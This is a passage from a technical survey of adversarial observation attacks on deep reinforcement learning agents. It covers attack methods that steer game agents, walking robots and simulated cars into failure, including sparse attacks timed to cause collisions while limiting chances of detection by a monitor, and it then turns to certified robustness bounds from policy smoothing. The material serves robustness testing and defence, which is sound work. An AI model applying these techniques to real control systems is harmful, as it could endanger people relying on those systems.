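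The search can be difficult even when the observation is small. In the underpowered-car task, the state has two numbers and the lowest possible score is −200. After the same amount of training against a DQN victim, SA-RL lowered the victim's score to −128 and PA-AD lowered it to −199.45. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the task's sparse rewards, which give the adversary little guidance while it explores. On the pole-balancing task, which has four observation numbers, the two attacks reached the same result, but PA-AD reached it sooner.

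SA-RL was also more sensitive to its training settings than PA-AD. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations on Walker2d, where the victim's return is about 4,470 without perturbations. About a fifth of the PA-AD adversaries brought the return below 2,000. Only one SA-RL adversary did, and most SA-RL adversaries left it between 4,000 and 4,500. A tester with time for only a few training runs could easily have concluded from SA-RL that the victim was robust.

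PA-AD trained faster than SA-RL, even though it runs an extra gradient search at every step. On Ant, 5 million steps took 3.8 hours with PA-AD and 4.9 hours with SA-RL, because SA-RL's network needs a larger output.

Both attacks learn by repeatedly running the victim under attack, which would make a physical robot fall many times. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) calls such sampling risky, so it builds its training data only from one-step attacks.

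### Planning a route to a chosen state

The idea of choosing actions first is older than PA-AD. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong et al., 2017) used it in the enchanting attack, which lures Atari agents into a chosen state. The attack plans with a neural network that predicts future video frames from a sequence of actions, and it involves no training against the victim.

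1. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences of $H$ actions, as if it controlled the agent completely.
2. The prediction network forecasts the frame that each sequence leads to.
3. The attacker keeps the 400 sequences whose final frames are closest to the target, adjusts the sampling probabilities to favour similar sequences, and repeats the process.
4. From the best sequence, the attacker takes the first action and searches for a small change to the current image that makes the victim choose it.
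5. After the victim has acted, the attacker plans again from the new state.

Replanning corrects for steps at which the victim takes a different action from the planned one.

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on agents trained with DQN and A3C, a close relative of A2C, in five games with a pixel budget of 0.007. To create a target, they saved the game, took $H$ random actions and recorded the resulting state. They then restored the game and attacked the agent. For horizons below 40 steps, the agent ended close enough to the target in more than 70% of trials in three of the games. The attack did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the network predicted future frames less accurately.

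These targets were favourable to the attacker, since at least one sequence of actions was known to reach each of them. Lin and colleagues don't compare the success rate with how often an undisturbed agent ends up equally close, so it is hard to measure how much the attack contributed. Reaching a chosen state lowers the return only if that state is bad for the victim.

### Making the victim imitate the worst policy

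Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also choose actions first, but their plan covers the whole task. They begin by training a separate agent from scratch to earn as little reward as possible. It controls its own actions and faces no perturbation budget. During the attack, this worst policy $\pi^-$ supplies the target in every state, and the attacker uses PGD or FGSM to minimise

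$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s+\delta)\,\|\,\pi^-(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

This is the reverse of MAD, which uses a similar divergence to push the victim away from its normal behaviour. Qiaoben and colleagues use a small grid to show why pushing away can fail. In the grid, the routes to the reward and to the worst outcome both pass through the same cell and turn right there. An attacker who changes the victim's action in that cell steers the victim away from the worst outcome.

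Imitation did more damage than SA-RL on three of the four robots. In the same tests, the return fell to −841 under imitation and −493 under SA-RL on Ant, 112 and 637 on Hopper, and −30 and 880 on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL did more damage, reducing the return to −658 compared with −315 for imitation. PA-AD also did less damage than SA-RL on HalfCheetah, and both PA-AD and imitation find the observation in a separate gradient search. HalfCheetah's policy may be hard to steer to a precise target, although neither paper tests this explanation.

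The reporting was also less favourable to the attacker than in the PA-AD experiments. Qiaoben and colleagues trained five worst policies for each task and used the one with the median result.

The Atari experiments tested each attack with one FGSM step and with ten PGD steps. The next table gives scores averaged over five episodes under $\ell_2$ budgets. The critic attack is designed to steer the policy toward actions with low Q-values.

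| Victim and game | No attack | Critic, PGD | Imitation, FGSM | Imitation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Qbert | 9,402 | 158 | 194 | 14 |
| DQN, SpaceInvaders | 509 | 96 | 47 | 0 |
| DQN, BeamRider | 2,252 | 150 | 308 | 7 |
| A2C, Qbert | 13,564 | 437 | 47 | 301 |
| A2C, SpaceInvaders | 634 | 148 | 80 | 27 |
| A2C, BeamRider | 15,222 | 248 | 455 | 188 |

For the DQN agent in BeamRider, imitation with FGSM did less damage than the critic attack, but imitation with PGD removed almost all of the score. A good target therefore helps little if the search for the observation is too weak. For the A2C agent in Qbert, however, FGSM did more damage than PGD, even though it is the weaker search. Five episodes are too few to rule out chance, but closer imitation also doesn't guarantee a lower return.

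Imitating the worst policy can backfire when the attacker can't make the victim follow it all the way. In the earlier trap example, action $x$ gave the victim 5. Action $y$ gave it 2 and led to a state worth 8 without further attack, or −20 if the attacker could force the worst actions there. Suppose the budget is too small to force them. The worst policy still chooses $y$, because the budget doesn't limit its actions. The imitation attack steers the victim to $y$ but can't force the worst actions afterward, so the victim collects 2 + 8 = 10. A one-step attack on Q would have chosen $x$ and held the victim to 5. PA-AD's director would learn during training that $y$ leaves the victim with more reward than $x$.

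Qiaoben and colleagues prove a bound on the victim's return that tightens as the imitation improves. One of its terms is

$$\frac{2\gamma C\sqrt{\beta_0/2}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\beta_0$ is the largest divergence between the attacked victim and the worst policy in any state, and $C$ measures how much better the attacked victim's actions are than the worst policy's. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a divergence of just 0.01, this term is about 1,400 times $C$. The bound therefore says little unless the imitation is almost perfect in every state, including states that the victim never visits.

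### Where the reduction stops helping

The gradient search for the observation can also get stuck in a local minimum. It may miss a perturbation within the budget that would produce the desired action, particularly if the attacker takes only one step. When Sun and colleagues attacked Atari agents trained to resist perturbations, they used 30 steps of PGD instead of FGSM because those agents' actions were harder to change. The extra computation recurs at every time step, both in training the director and during the attack.

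All three methods that choose actions first also need the victim's gradients or a substitute for them. Xiao and colleagues record a hidden victim's Q-values on a set of observations, train a copy to reproduce them, and compute the perturbations on the copy. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar approach for PA-AD but did not test it, and their optimality theorem wouldn't cover it. Fan and colleagues' experiments showed that the damage can depend heavily on how good the copy is. SA-RL needs neither gradients nor a copy because it only has to run the victim.

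The saving disappears if the victim has more actions than numbers in its observation. If a victim reads four numbers and samples from 100 actions, SA-RL has to learn four outputs, while PA-AD has to learn 99 for its director and still needs the actor's search. In the linear example, the observation and the action are each a single number, so choosing the action first saves nothing.

Sun and colleagues present policy perturbations as a common framework for observation and action attacks, and propose using the director's targets to perturb actions directly. But the two kinds of attacker can reach different actions. The Ant attack of Nie and colleagues takes 30 PGD steps over the eight torques and can use any combination of changes within its limit, including some that no allowed observation would produce. In the lava grid of McMahan and colleagues, this kind of freedom made the best action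 attack more damaging than the best observation attack. However, a small observation budget spread over many sensitive inputs can move a torque further than a tight action limit would allow. A victim's return under one kind of attack therefore does not bound its return under the other, unless the tester has checked which actions each attacker can reach.

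## Choosing when to attack

The attacks described so far can perturb every step of an episode. Many attackers would rather perturb only a few steps, because each altered observation gives a monitor another chance to detect the attack, and because they may have access only briefly. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) gives the example of hospital treatment, where a delay between measuring a patient and acting on the result leaves time for a single well-chosen change.

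To describe such an attack, let $x_t$ be 1 if the attacker perturbs step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\Gamma$ be the largest number of steps the attacker may perturb. An observation attacker still minimises the victim's expected return, but now chooses both $x$ and $\delta$, subject to

$$a_t = \pi(o_t + x_t\delta_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad x_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_t x_t \le \Gamma.$$

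Lin and colleagues posed the problem this way in 2017, in the paper that also introduced the enchanting attack.

### Why gradient descent can't pick the steps

An episode of $T$ steps has $2^T$ patterns of attacked and unattacked steps. The cap on attacked steps rules out most of them but leaves far too many to try, because each pattern requires its own search for the best perturbations. There are 31,931 patterns with 30 steps and a cap of 4, and about $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ with 1,000 steps and a cap of 10.

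Gradient descent improves a solution by small changes, but $x_t$ can only be 0 or 1. Even if the attacker allows fractions, the victim receives only the product $x_t\delta_t$. If both factors start at zero, changing either one alone has no effect, so both gradients are zero and the search never moves.

Replacing the product with a single variable $p_t$ avoids this. The constraints then reduce to $\sum_t \|p_t\| \le \Gamma\epsilon$, with each $\|p_t\|$ at most $\epsilon$. This is the earlier $\ell_1$ budget across time with an added limit on each step, and it doesn't guarantee that the attack uses only a few steps. If the cap is 4 attacked steps out of 30, the solution could be a perturbation of $0.13\epsilon$ at every step, and rounding each fraction to the nearest whole number would leave no attack.

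In a small, known environment, the attacker can add the number of remaining attacks to the state and work backwards from the end, as Mannor and colleagues did for limited deviations. In larger environments, attackers usually use a rule to choose when to attack, then an ordinary gradient search to find the perturbation.

### Attacking when the victim has a strong preference

The strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues measures how strongly the victim prefers its best action to its worst:

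$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s).$$

The attacker perturbs the observation when $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$ and searches for a perturbation that makes the victim take its least preferred action. For a DQN victim, a softmax first converts the Q-values to probabilities.

In Pong, the gap grows as the ball approaches the paddle. In one episode, a perturbation at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball, while a perturbation at step 25 didn't affect the score.

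Lin and colleagues used the same agents and pixel budget as for the enchanting attack. On average over five Atari games, perturbing 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as perturbing all of them. The attacker has to tune the threshold $\beta$ in advance, and it doesn't strictly cap the number of attacked steps, which still varies between episodes.

The gap is also a rough measure of how much the choice of action matters. When the Q-values of two actions differ by 0.1, 1 or 10, the softmax gives gaps of 0.05, 0.46 and almost 1, so a suitable threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. For an A3C victim, the gap measures only the policy's certainty, which can be high even when the choice hardly matters. The formula also needs a discrete set of actions, so *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes the Tentative Frame Attack to time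 attacks selectively in continuous control.

A later comparison was less favourable to timing. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents in Breakout, including one trained with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. The table gives mean scores over ten runs. In the last two columns, the attacker had no access to the victim and computed perturbations on a substitute policy.

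| Victim | No attack | FGSM, every step | Strategically timed | FGSM, substitute | Timed, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 58 | 118 | 68 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 55 | 120 | 68 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 58 | 128 | 70 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 44 | 130 | 69 |

Attacking every step did more damage than the timed attack when the attacker used the victim's own gradients, but less when it used a substitute's. An attacker that always found the best perturbation could never gain by skipping a step, but a poor perturbation can help the victim, and skipping steps avoids some of these. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the original timed attack also aims at the worst action, whereas FGSM usually just pushes the victim away from its preferred one.

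### Predicting the damage

Instead of reading the victim's preferences, an attacker can predict what a wrong action would lead to. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the critical point attack. At each step, the attacker:

1. uses a learned model to predict where the undisturbed victim will be $M$ steps later;
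2. makes the same prediction for every possible sequence of $N$ forced actions, after which the victim acts normally again;
3. compares the predictions using a hand-written measure of danger;
4. attacks if some sequence changes the measure by more than a threshold, and otherwise waits.

If $M$ is larger than $N$, the prediction includes the victim's attempts to recover. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the measure was the car's distance from the centre of the road. In one run, no sequence looked harmful enough at step 36, but at step 64 the model predicted that an attack would put the car in serious danger by step 67. The formula uses the absolute change in the measure, so, taken literally, it would also select an attack that moved a car from far off-centre back to the centre.

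A successful attack took one perturbed step in TORCS and two in Pong and Breakout. Kos and Song's simpler method of perturbing at regular intervals needed about 120 perturbed steps per episode. These counts don't show how the return compares with the return under an attack at every step. In Pong, for instance, the agent loses one point for each ball it misses. If each miss takes two perturbed steps, losing all 21 points takes 42 steps, still a small part of a game.

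Trying every sequence is practical only for short attacks, because six actions give 36 two-step sequences but 7,776 five-step sequences. The danger measure also requires knowledge of the task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried using the predicted reward instead, but it became inaccurate when predicted further ahead.

Their second method, the antagonist attack, trains an adversary on the victim's reward to decide both when to attack and what to make the victim do. It requires neither a model nor a danger measure, and it needed fewer than five steps in four MuJoCo tasks.

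### Learning when to make a car crash

Driving suits sparse attacks because a brief mistake at a junction can cause a collision. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) attacks cars in the traffic simulator SUMO during a left turn without traffic lights and while merging from a ramp. The victim policy controls only the car's acceleration, and an episode lasts at most 30 steps. In the main test, the attacker could perturb four steps, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05.

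The adversary receives the traffic state, the acceleration the victim was about to choose and the number of attacks left. It outputs a decision to attack or wait and a target acceleration for the victim. A 50-step gradient search then looks for an observation that makes the victim choose that acceleration. This resembles PA-AD's director and actor, but adds the decision of whether to attack at each step.

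The adversary earns a reward only when its attack causes a collision. Under a strict cap, it causes few collisions early in training, so it has little to learn from. Fan, Lei and Chang therefore trained an "expert" network to imitate recorded attacks that had succeeded. The recordings came from adversaries trained with the group's earlier method, *Less is More* (2024), which achieved collision rates above 90% in most of its tests. Training penalizes the new adversary for behaving differently from the expert, and the penalty shrinks as the new adversary's results improve.

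The next table gives collision rates, averaged over five trained adversaries. SAC is a training method that encourages varied actions.

| Victim and task | No attack | Learned without expert | Learned with expert | Steps attacked, with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 2% | 54.7% | 63.7% | 3.1 |
| PPO, merging | 0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 2.7 |
| SAC, left turn | 1% | 72.3% | 81.2% | 2.7 |
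| SAC, merging | 1% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 3.0 |
| TD3, left turn | 1% | 39.2% | 80.5% | 2.9 |
| TD3, merging | 0% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 3.1 |

About three perturbed observations were usually enough to cause a crash. The expert raised the average collision rate from 64% to 72%, but most of that gain came from the left turn against TD3. Without that case, the average rose from 69% to 71%. In the left turn against TD3, results varied widely among adversaries trained without the expert, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with less than 1 with the expert. The expert's main benefit may therefore be to prevent failed training runs.

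All the adversaries in this test had the same cap, so the test doesn't measure how many more crashes an attack at every step would cause. The training procedure may also miss some opportunities. According to the pseudocode, the simulation restarts as soon as the adversary has used its last attack, so the adversary gets no reward for a crash that would have happened a few steps later. This favours attacks that cause an immediate collision over those that lead the car gradually into danger.

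### When the victim can recover

A crash or a missed ball is final, but many controllers can recover from a single push. In the earlier one-number system, for example, the victim halves the state at every step, so a push of 1 leaves 0.5 after one step and about 0.03 after five.

Suppose the state starts at 0 and the attacker may make three pushes of 1.

- If the pushes are far apart, the state never exceeds 1. Each push costs the victim 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or about 1.33 points, for a total loss of 4.
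- If the pushes are consecutive, the state reaches 1, 1.5 and 1.75 before it decays. The total loss is 7.33.

The difference is larger if the victim fails beyond some limit. If a robot falls when the state reaches 1.6, three consecutive pushes make it fall. Pushing at every second step takes the state to at most 1.33, so the robot would stay up even if the attacker perturbed half the steps of a very long episode. Lee and colleagues observed a similar problem with the $\ell_1$ version of LAS, where the lander refired its engine between bursts.

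Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found cases on simulated MuJoCo robots where attacks at isolated key moments didn't reduce performance enough. Their attack, SequΛ, uses ideas from critical-moment attacks to choose one short window and perturbs every step within it. It was as effective as attacks that could spread their steps over the episode.

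A window is also easier to use in practice, because the attacker needs access only once. It greatly reduces the number of patterns too, since a 10-step window can start at only 991 steps in a 1,000-step episode.

These findings are compatible with the case for sparse attacks. In TORCS and Pong, a single mistake can be irreversible, so one or two steps are enough if the attacker picks the right moment. An attacker may need to push a walking robot several times in a row, but the total can still be small. The antagonist attack allows for this, since the adversary can use its maximum of five steps consecutively. An attacker who ranks steps by the damage each would do alone could miss such a sequence, because each push looks harmless by itself.

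### Choosing sensor readings instead of moments

An attack can also target only some of the policy's inputs. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without touching hazards. A perturbation spread evenly over the robot's readings pushed it slightly off course, but it recovered and reached the goal. When the same budget was concentrated on readings from in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

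Their attack, STAR, perturbs every step but learns which readings to change most. A neural network outputs a mask $M(s)$ that marks each reading as critical (1) or redundant (0). The attack then softens the mask and multiplies it by the sign of a gradient:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\big[\beta M(s) + (1-\beta)(1-M(s))\big]\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J).$$

Here $J$ measures how far the victim's action moves from its normal one. With $\beta = 0.75$, critical readings change by $0.75\epsilon$ and redundant ones by $0.25\epsilon$. The attacker trains the mask to lower the victim's return, so the mask can favour perturbations that steer the victim into vulnerable states later.

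Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, making a smaller change to one reading doesn't allow a larger change to another. The mask can still help by learning to suppress changes that alter the victim's action without lowering its return.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues support the design of STAR with two theorems about when an attack succeeds, but the central quantity in both is always zero, because it sums the changes in the victim's action probabilities over all actions, and those probabilities add up to 1 before and after the attack. As a result, the condition they call necessary is always true, and the one they call sufficient holds only if the attack doesn't change the victim's behaviour. Their training objective also has no term for how widely the victim's states are spread, although according to the theory an attack should spread them. The evidence for STAR therefore comes from its experiments.

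Those experiments used two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, in episodes of up to 400 control steps. The table gives the average reward per step over 20 episodes. The strongest baseline was DI²-FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM that also varies the input. Like the others, it perturbs every step.

| Robot | Limit $\epsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | DI²-FGSM | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
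| Aliengo | 0.025 | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.819 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
| ANYmal | 0.1 | 1.141 | 1.128 | 0.947 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

STAR reduced the reward by 34% on Aliengo and 37% on ANYmal, compared with 28% and 31% for DI²-FGSM. The paper reports the ANYmal reductions as 45% and 38% because it divides by Aliengo's unattacked reward. None of the baselines plans ahead, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from the mask and how much from training on the return. A test against PA-AD or SA-RL would be more informative.

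### Perturbations that depend on earlier ones

He and colleagues perturb every step but generate each perturbation from the preceding steps. Their Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT) reads past states, actions and perturbations over three windows, which by default cover 5, 10 and 20 steps.

AAT uses a signal for how much damage is possible in each state, though it doesn't choose when to attack. The signal is the advantage $A$, the estimated benefit to the attacker of one perturbation over a baseline for the same situation. To limit the effect of overestimates, AAT replaces $A$ with $A/(1+\lambda|A|)$. With $\lambda = 1$, advantages of 1, 10 and 100 become 0.5, 0.91 and 0.99. During the attack, one network predicts the highest advantage available, and the transformer generates a perturbation intended to achieve it.

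In Breakout, AAT reduced the DQN agent's score to 6.6 and the PPO agent's to 6.9, compared with 34 and 41 for FGSM applied at every step. He et al. report that AAT outperformed earlier attacks trained on the victim's reward by about 3%. The Breakout results are consistent with that figure if it is a percentage of the unattacked score. AAT and the best earlier attack were practically equal against DQN, but against PPO the earlier attack only reduced the score to 34, compared with 6.9 for AAT.

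The baseline attacks may have been weaker than they could have been. PA-AD left the DQN agent with 46 points, more than FGSM did, although PA-AD outperformed one-step attacks in every game in its original tests. AAT also depends on recordings of effective attacks. In Seaquest, it reduced the DQN agent's score from 2,385 to 360 after training on episodes in which FGSM had been very effective, but only to 2,326 after training on episodes with random attacks.

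In a football simulation, FGSM and the timed attack often made the player lose the ball, but the team still earned positive rewards at most steps. AAT tended to make players pass to opponents, which gave the other side chances to score.

Russo and Proutiere showed that if the victim has no memory and the attacker sees the true state, the best perturbation depends only on that state. A record of past perturbations may still help a network that learns from limited data, or make up for information missing from the observation.

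History becomes essential when the constraint itself links the steps. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, a study of training for safe reinforcement learning, limit how quickly the perturbation may change:

$$\|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\| \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\|\delta_{t-1}\|.$$

This constraint allows a sensor to drift gradually but not to jump back and forth. The attacker's state must now include the previous perturbation and the current limit $\bar\epsilon_t$.

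The limit never decreases, so the constraint weakens over time. Suppose a single reading may be off by at most 0.05, the first change may be at most 0.01, and $\alpha = 0.1$. An attacker who pushes as hard as possible in one direction reaches 0.05 at the fourth step. By step 21, $\bar\epsilon_t$ exceeds 0.1, enough to jump from +0.05 to −0.05, so the constraint no longer restricts the attacker.

Xu and colleagues tested a coupled attacker that tries to both lower the reward and raise the safety cost. It perturbs every step within the same $\ell_\infty$ limit as the uncoupled attackers. The table gives reward / cost for an ordinary safe policy, averaged over ten training seeds with 50 episodes each.

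| Task | No attack | MAD | Maximum cost | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 808 / 7.8 | 728 / 20.8 | 904 / 76.4 | 631 / 75.4 |
| Ball-Run | 1,132 / 4.6 | 1,027 / 49.0 | 1,209 / 10.6 | 1,058 / 241.5 |
| Car-Circle | 175 / 0.2 | 175 / 0.4 | 197 / 25.6 | 151 / 2.7 |
| Car-Run | 814 / 0.0 | 770 / 0.2 | 882 / 282 | 684 / 30.8 |

The coupled attacker produced the lowest reward in three tasks but caused the highest cost in only one. Its strength probably comes from its objective, since MAD and the maximum-cost attack don't try to lower the reward. Coupling can't be the source, because an uncoupled attacker could use any sequence of perturbations that the coupled one can. Running the same objective with and without the coupling constraint would measure how much less damage an attacker does when it has to change the perturbation gradually.

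## How close the search comes to the true minimum

Let $J_{\min}$ be the lowest expected return that any attack within the budget can cause. The victim's expected return under any such attack that a tester finds is therefore an upper bound on $J_{\min}$. For example, MAD gave a bound of 3,443 points for the robustly trained Hopper policy, and the robust-critic attack lowered it to 1,236.

A failed attack therefore proves nothing about robustness. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, give a warning from image classification, where more advanced attacks broke 13 published defences. Proof of robustness has to come from the other side, as a certified lower bound:

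$$J_{\text{certified}} \le J_{\min} \le J_{\text{attack}}.$$

The upper bound also has a sampling error, because testers estimate each return from a limited number of episodes. Suppose 50 attacks each have a true return of 1,000, and each measured average has a standard error of 100. The lowest of the 50 averages will typically be about 775. A tester who reports the strongest of many attacks should therefore run it again on fresh episodes.

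### Signs of a failed search

Gradient search can stop above the minimum for several reasons, and each leaves signs that a tester can check.

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Local minima | Different starting points lead to different returns | Restart from many random perturbations |
| Flat or misleading gradients | The perturbation barely moves, or does no more damage than noise | Compare the gradient with the measured effect of a small change, and try a gradient-free search |
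| Poor surrogate | The surrogate improves but the return doesn't fall | Check whether the surrogate ranks a set of perturbations in the same order as their returns |
| Short horizon | Planning further ahead does more damage | Keep doubling the horizon until the return stops falling |
| Too few steps or restarts | The return is still falling when the search ends | Repeat with ten times the computation |

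Even the three-step example with a per-step budget of 1 has six local minima, with returns of −8.83, −5.33, −4.45, −3.58, −1.95 and −1.20. If 5% of random starting points in a larger problem led to the best minimum, 20 restarts would miss it 36% of the time and 60 restarts would miss it 5% of the time.

For any attack, failing either of two further checks means the search is at fault. First, the lowest return found should never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Second, with an enormous budget, the attack should reduce the return to about the worst that the victim's own actions can produce. Passing both checks is weaker evidence that the search works, since it can still settle at a minimum that is not the lowest.

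Testers also need to vary the kind of attacker. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added attackers that plan further ahead than the usual greedy ones. Policies trained with a penalty on sensitivity to perturbations failed increasingly as these attacks became stronger or more frequent.

### Adding noise to obtain a guarantee

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, gives a lower bound without searching for an attack. It changes the victim by adding random noise to all of the victim's observations.

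1. At every step, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in the observation, then let the policy act on the result.
2. Play many episodes without an attacker and record how often the agent succeeds, for instance by winning a round of Pong.
3. Subtract a margin for sampling error, which gives a success probability $p$ that holds with high confidence.
4. For an attacker with a total $\ell_2$ budget $B$ over the episode, the probability of success is at least
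$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big),$$
where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$.

If the agent's success rate without an attack, $p$, is 90%, its guaranteed success rate under attack is 78% for a budget of $0.5\sigma$, 61% for $\sigma$ and 24% for $2\sigma$. The noise hides small perturbations because a reading shifted by $0.5\sigma$ has nearly the same distribution as an unshifted one. More noise strengthens the guarantee for a given $p$, but it also makes the task harder, which lowers $p$.

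The formula was already known for image classifiers, but policies need a separate proof because the attacker can adapt. The attacker can learn something about the noise in the victim's first observation from its first action, and use that to choose the second perturbation. Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound still holds in this case. They start at the end of the episode and replace the last two perturbations with a single one of the same combined $\ell_2$ size, which leaves the worst-case probability unchanged. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first step, where the original formula applies.

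When the return can take many values, one can apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each value and add up the results. If the return is the number of wins, for example, the guaranteed average is the sum of the guaranteed probabilities of at least one win, at least two wins, and so on.

### The size of the gap

Kumar and colleagues certified agents on CartPole, Freeway, Mountain Car and a version of Pong that ends after one point, using 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence. On CartPole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score was higher than an ordinary agent's score under a real attack.

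Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, averaging the victim's Q-values over 128 noise samples to get useful gradients. The agents scored well above their guarantees, but the researchers can't tell whether the guarantees were too low or the attack was too weak. The attack has a known handicap because it shifts the victim's average preference, but the victim acts on a single noisy observation that the attacker can't predict.

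The guarantee became useless in a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. The formula allows for environments where one early perturbation ruins every later reward, but each point in Pong depends only loosely on the previous one.

A simple game shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the agent plays 20 independent rounds and wins a round if that round's noisy reading falls below a threshold, which happens 90% of the time. The strongest attack divides its $\ell_2$ budget equally among the rounds. The table gives the average number of wins.

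| Total budget | No attack | Strongest attack | Guarantee, exact probabilities | Guarantee, 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | 18.0 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| $2\sigma$ | 18.0 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 9.2 |
| $4\sigma$ | 18.0 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 0.5 |

The third and fourth columns differ because of the formula's pessimistic assumption about how rounds affect each other. The last column adds sampling error, which matters far more for large budgets. With 10,000 episodes and a standard 95% confidence band, the tester can't rule out a 1.4% chance of winning no rounds. An attack of size $4\sigma$ could raise that to 96%, so the guarantee collapses even though the agent would still win 13 rounds. Sharper estimates of rare failures help, and Kumar and colleagues used one for CartPole.

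### Reweighting recorded episodes

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) certify the average return of a smoothed policy more directly. They record returns from noisy episodes without an attacker, then calculate how low the average could go if an attacker made bad episodes more frequent. The budget limits how far the attacker can shift the episodes' probabilities.

For an $\ell_1$ budget, the limit is the total variation distance, the largest amount of probability the attacker can move from some outcomes to others. Suppose nine out of ten episodes return 200 and the tenth returns 50, for an average of 185. A budget of $0.5\sigma$ lets the attacker move about 20% of the probability. In the worst case, the attacker moves all of it from 200 to 50, which lowers the average to 155.

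Finding the worst reweighting is a convex problem with two unknowns, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum. *ReCePS* uses 1,000 episodes to find those two numbers and 10,000 new episodes to compute a bound that holds with 99% confidence. Once the episodes are available, the computation takes 0.016 seconds per budget on CartPole, compared with 0.039 for the earlier method. On Freeway, both methods take about 0.03 seconds.

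For $\ell_2$ budgets, *ReCePS* reports higher guarantees than Kumar and colleagues' method, especially on Freeway, though the advantage shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. The improvement must come from how *ReCePS* handles limited samples. If the distribution of returns is known exactly, no valid method that uses only that distribution can improve on Kumar and colleagues' bound, because an attack reaches that bound in at least one environment.

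*ReCePS* also covers attacks that replace a limited number of discrete actions. Smoothing here makes the policy take a non-preferred action with some probability. On CartPole, Mu and colleagues compared the guarantee with an adapted version of the strategically timed attack. More randomness made the policy more robust.

### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended *ReCePS* to the exponential utility

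$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which penalises variation in the return $G$. With $\beta = -0.2$, a policy that always earns 10 has a utility of 10. One that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability has the same average but a utility of only 3.4.

| Task | Noise $\sigma$ | Values of $\beta$ in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.05 | 0, −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 |
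| CartPole | 0.2 | 0 and several negative values |
| Machine replacement | 0.5 | 0, −0.1, −0.3, −0.6 |

Li and colleagues certified policies under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets, which ranged from 0 to 1 on Lunar Lander. Risk-averse training generally raised the guarantees, even for the ordinary average ($\beta = 0$). On Lunar Lander, the guarantees improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The third task, in which the agent decides when to repair a machine that gradually wears out, suggests a reason. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change its decision, but an overcautious agent wastes money on repairs.

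Li and colleagues report the largest benefit at large budgets, where the guarantees are weakest. On Lunar Lander, an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.2 is $4\sigma$ and lets the attacker move 95% of the probability. The bound then depends almost entirely on the worst recorded episodes. Risk-averse training may raise the bound by reducing the reward lost to ordinary bad luck, without making the policy much harder to attack. The study certifies lower bounds but doesn't attack the policies, so it reports no returns under attack to compare with the bounds.

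Both papers calculate as if the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' theorem justifies this for $\ell_2$ budgets, and also for $\ell_1$ budgets, since the $\ell_2$ norm is never larger than the $\ell_1$ norm. The theorem doesn't cover every norm that Li and colleagues' framework allows. For example, if each observation is a single reading, an attacker with an $\ell_4$ budget of 1 could perturb one observation by 1 or sixteen observations by 0.5 each. The sixteen perturbations together have an $\ell_2$ norm of 2, so they can do more than the calculation assumes.

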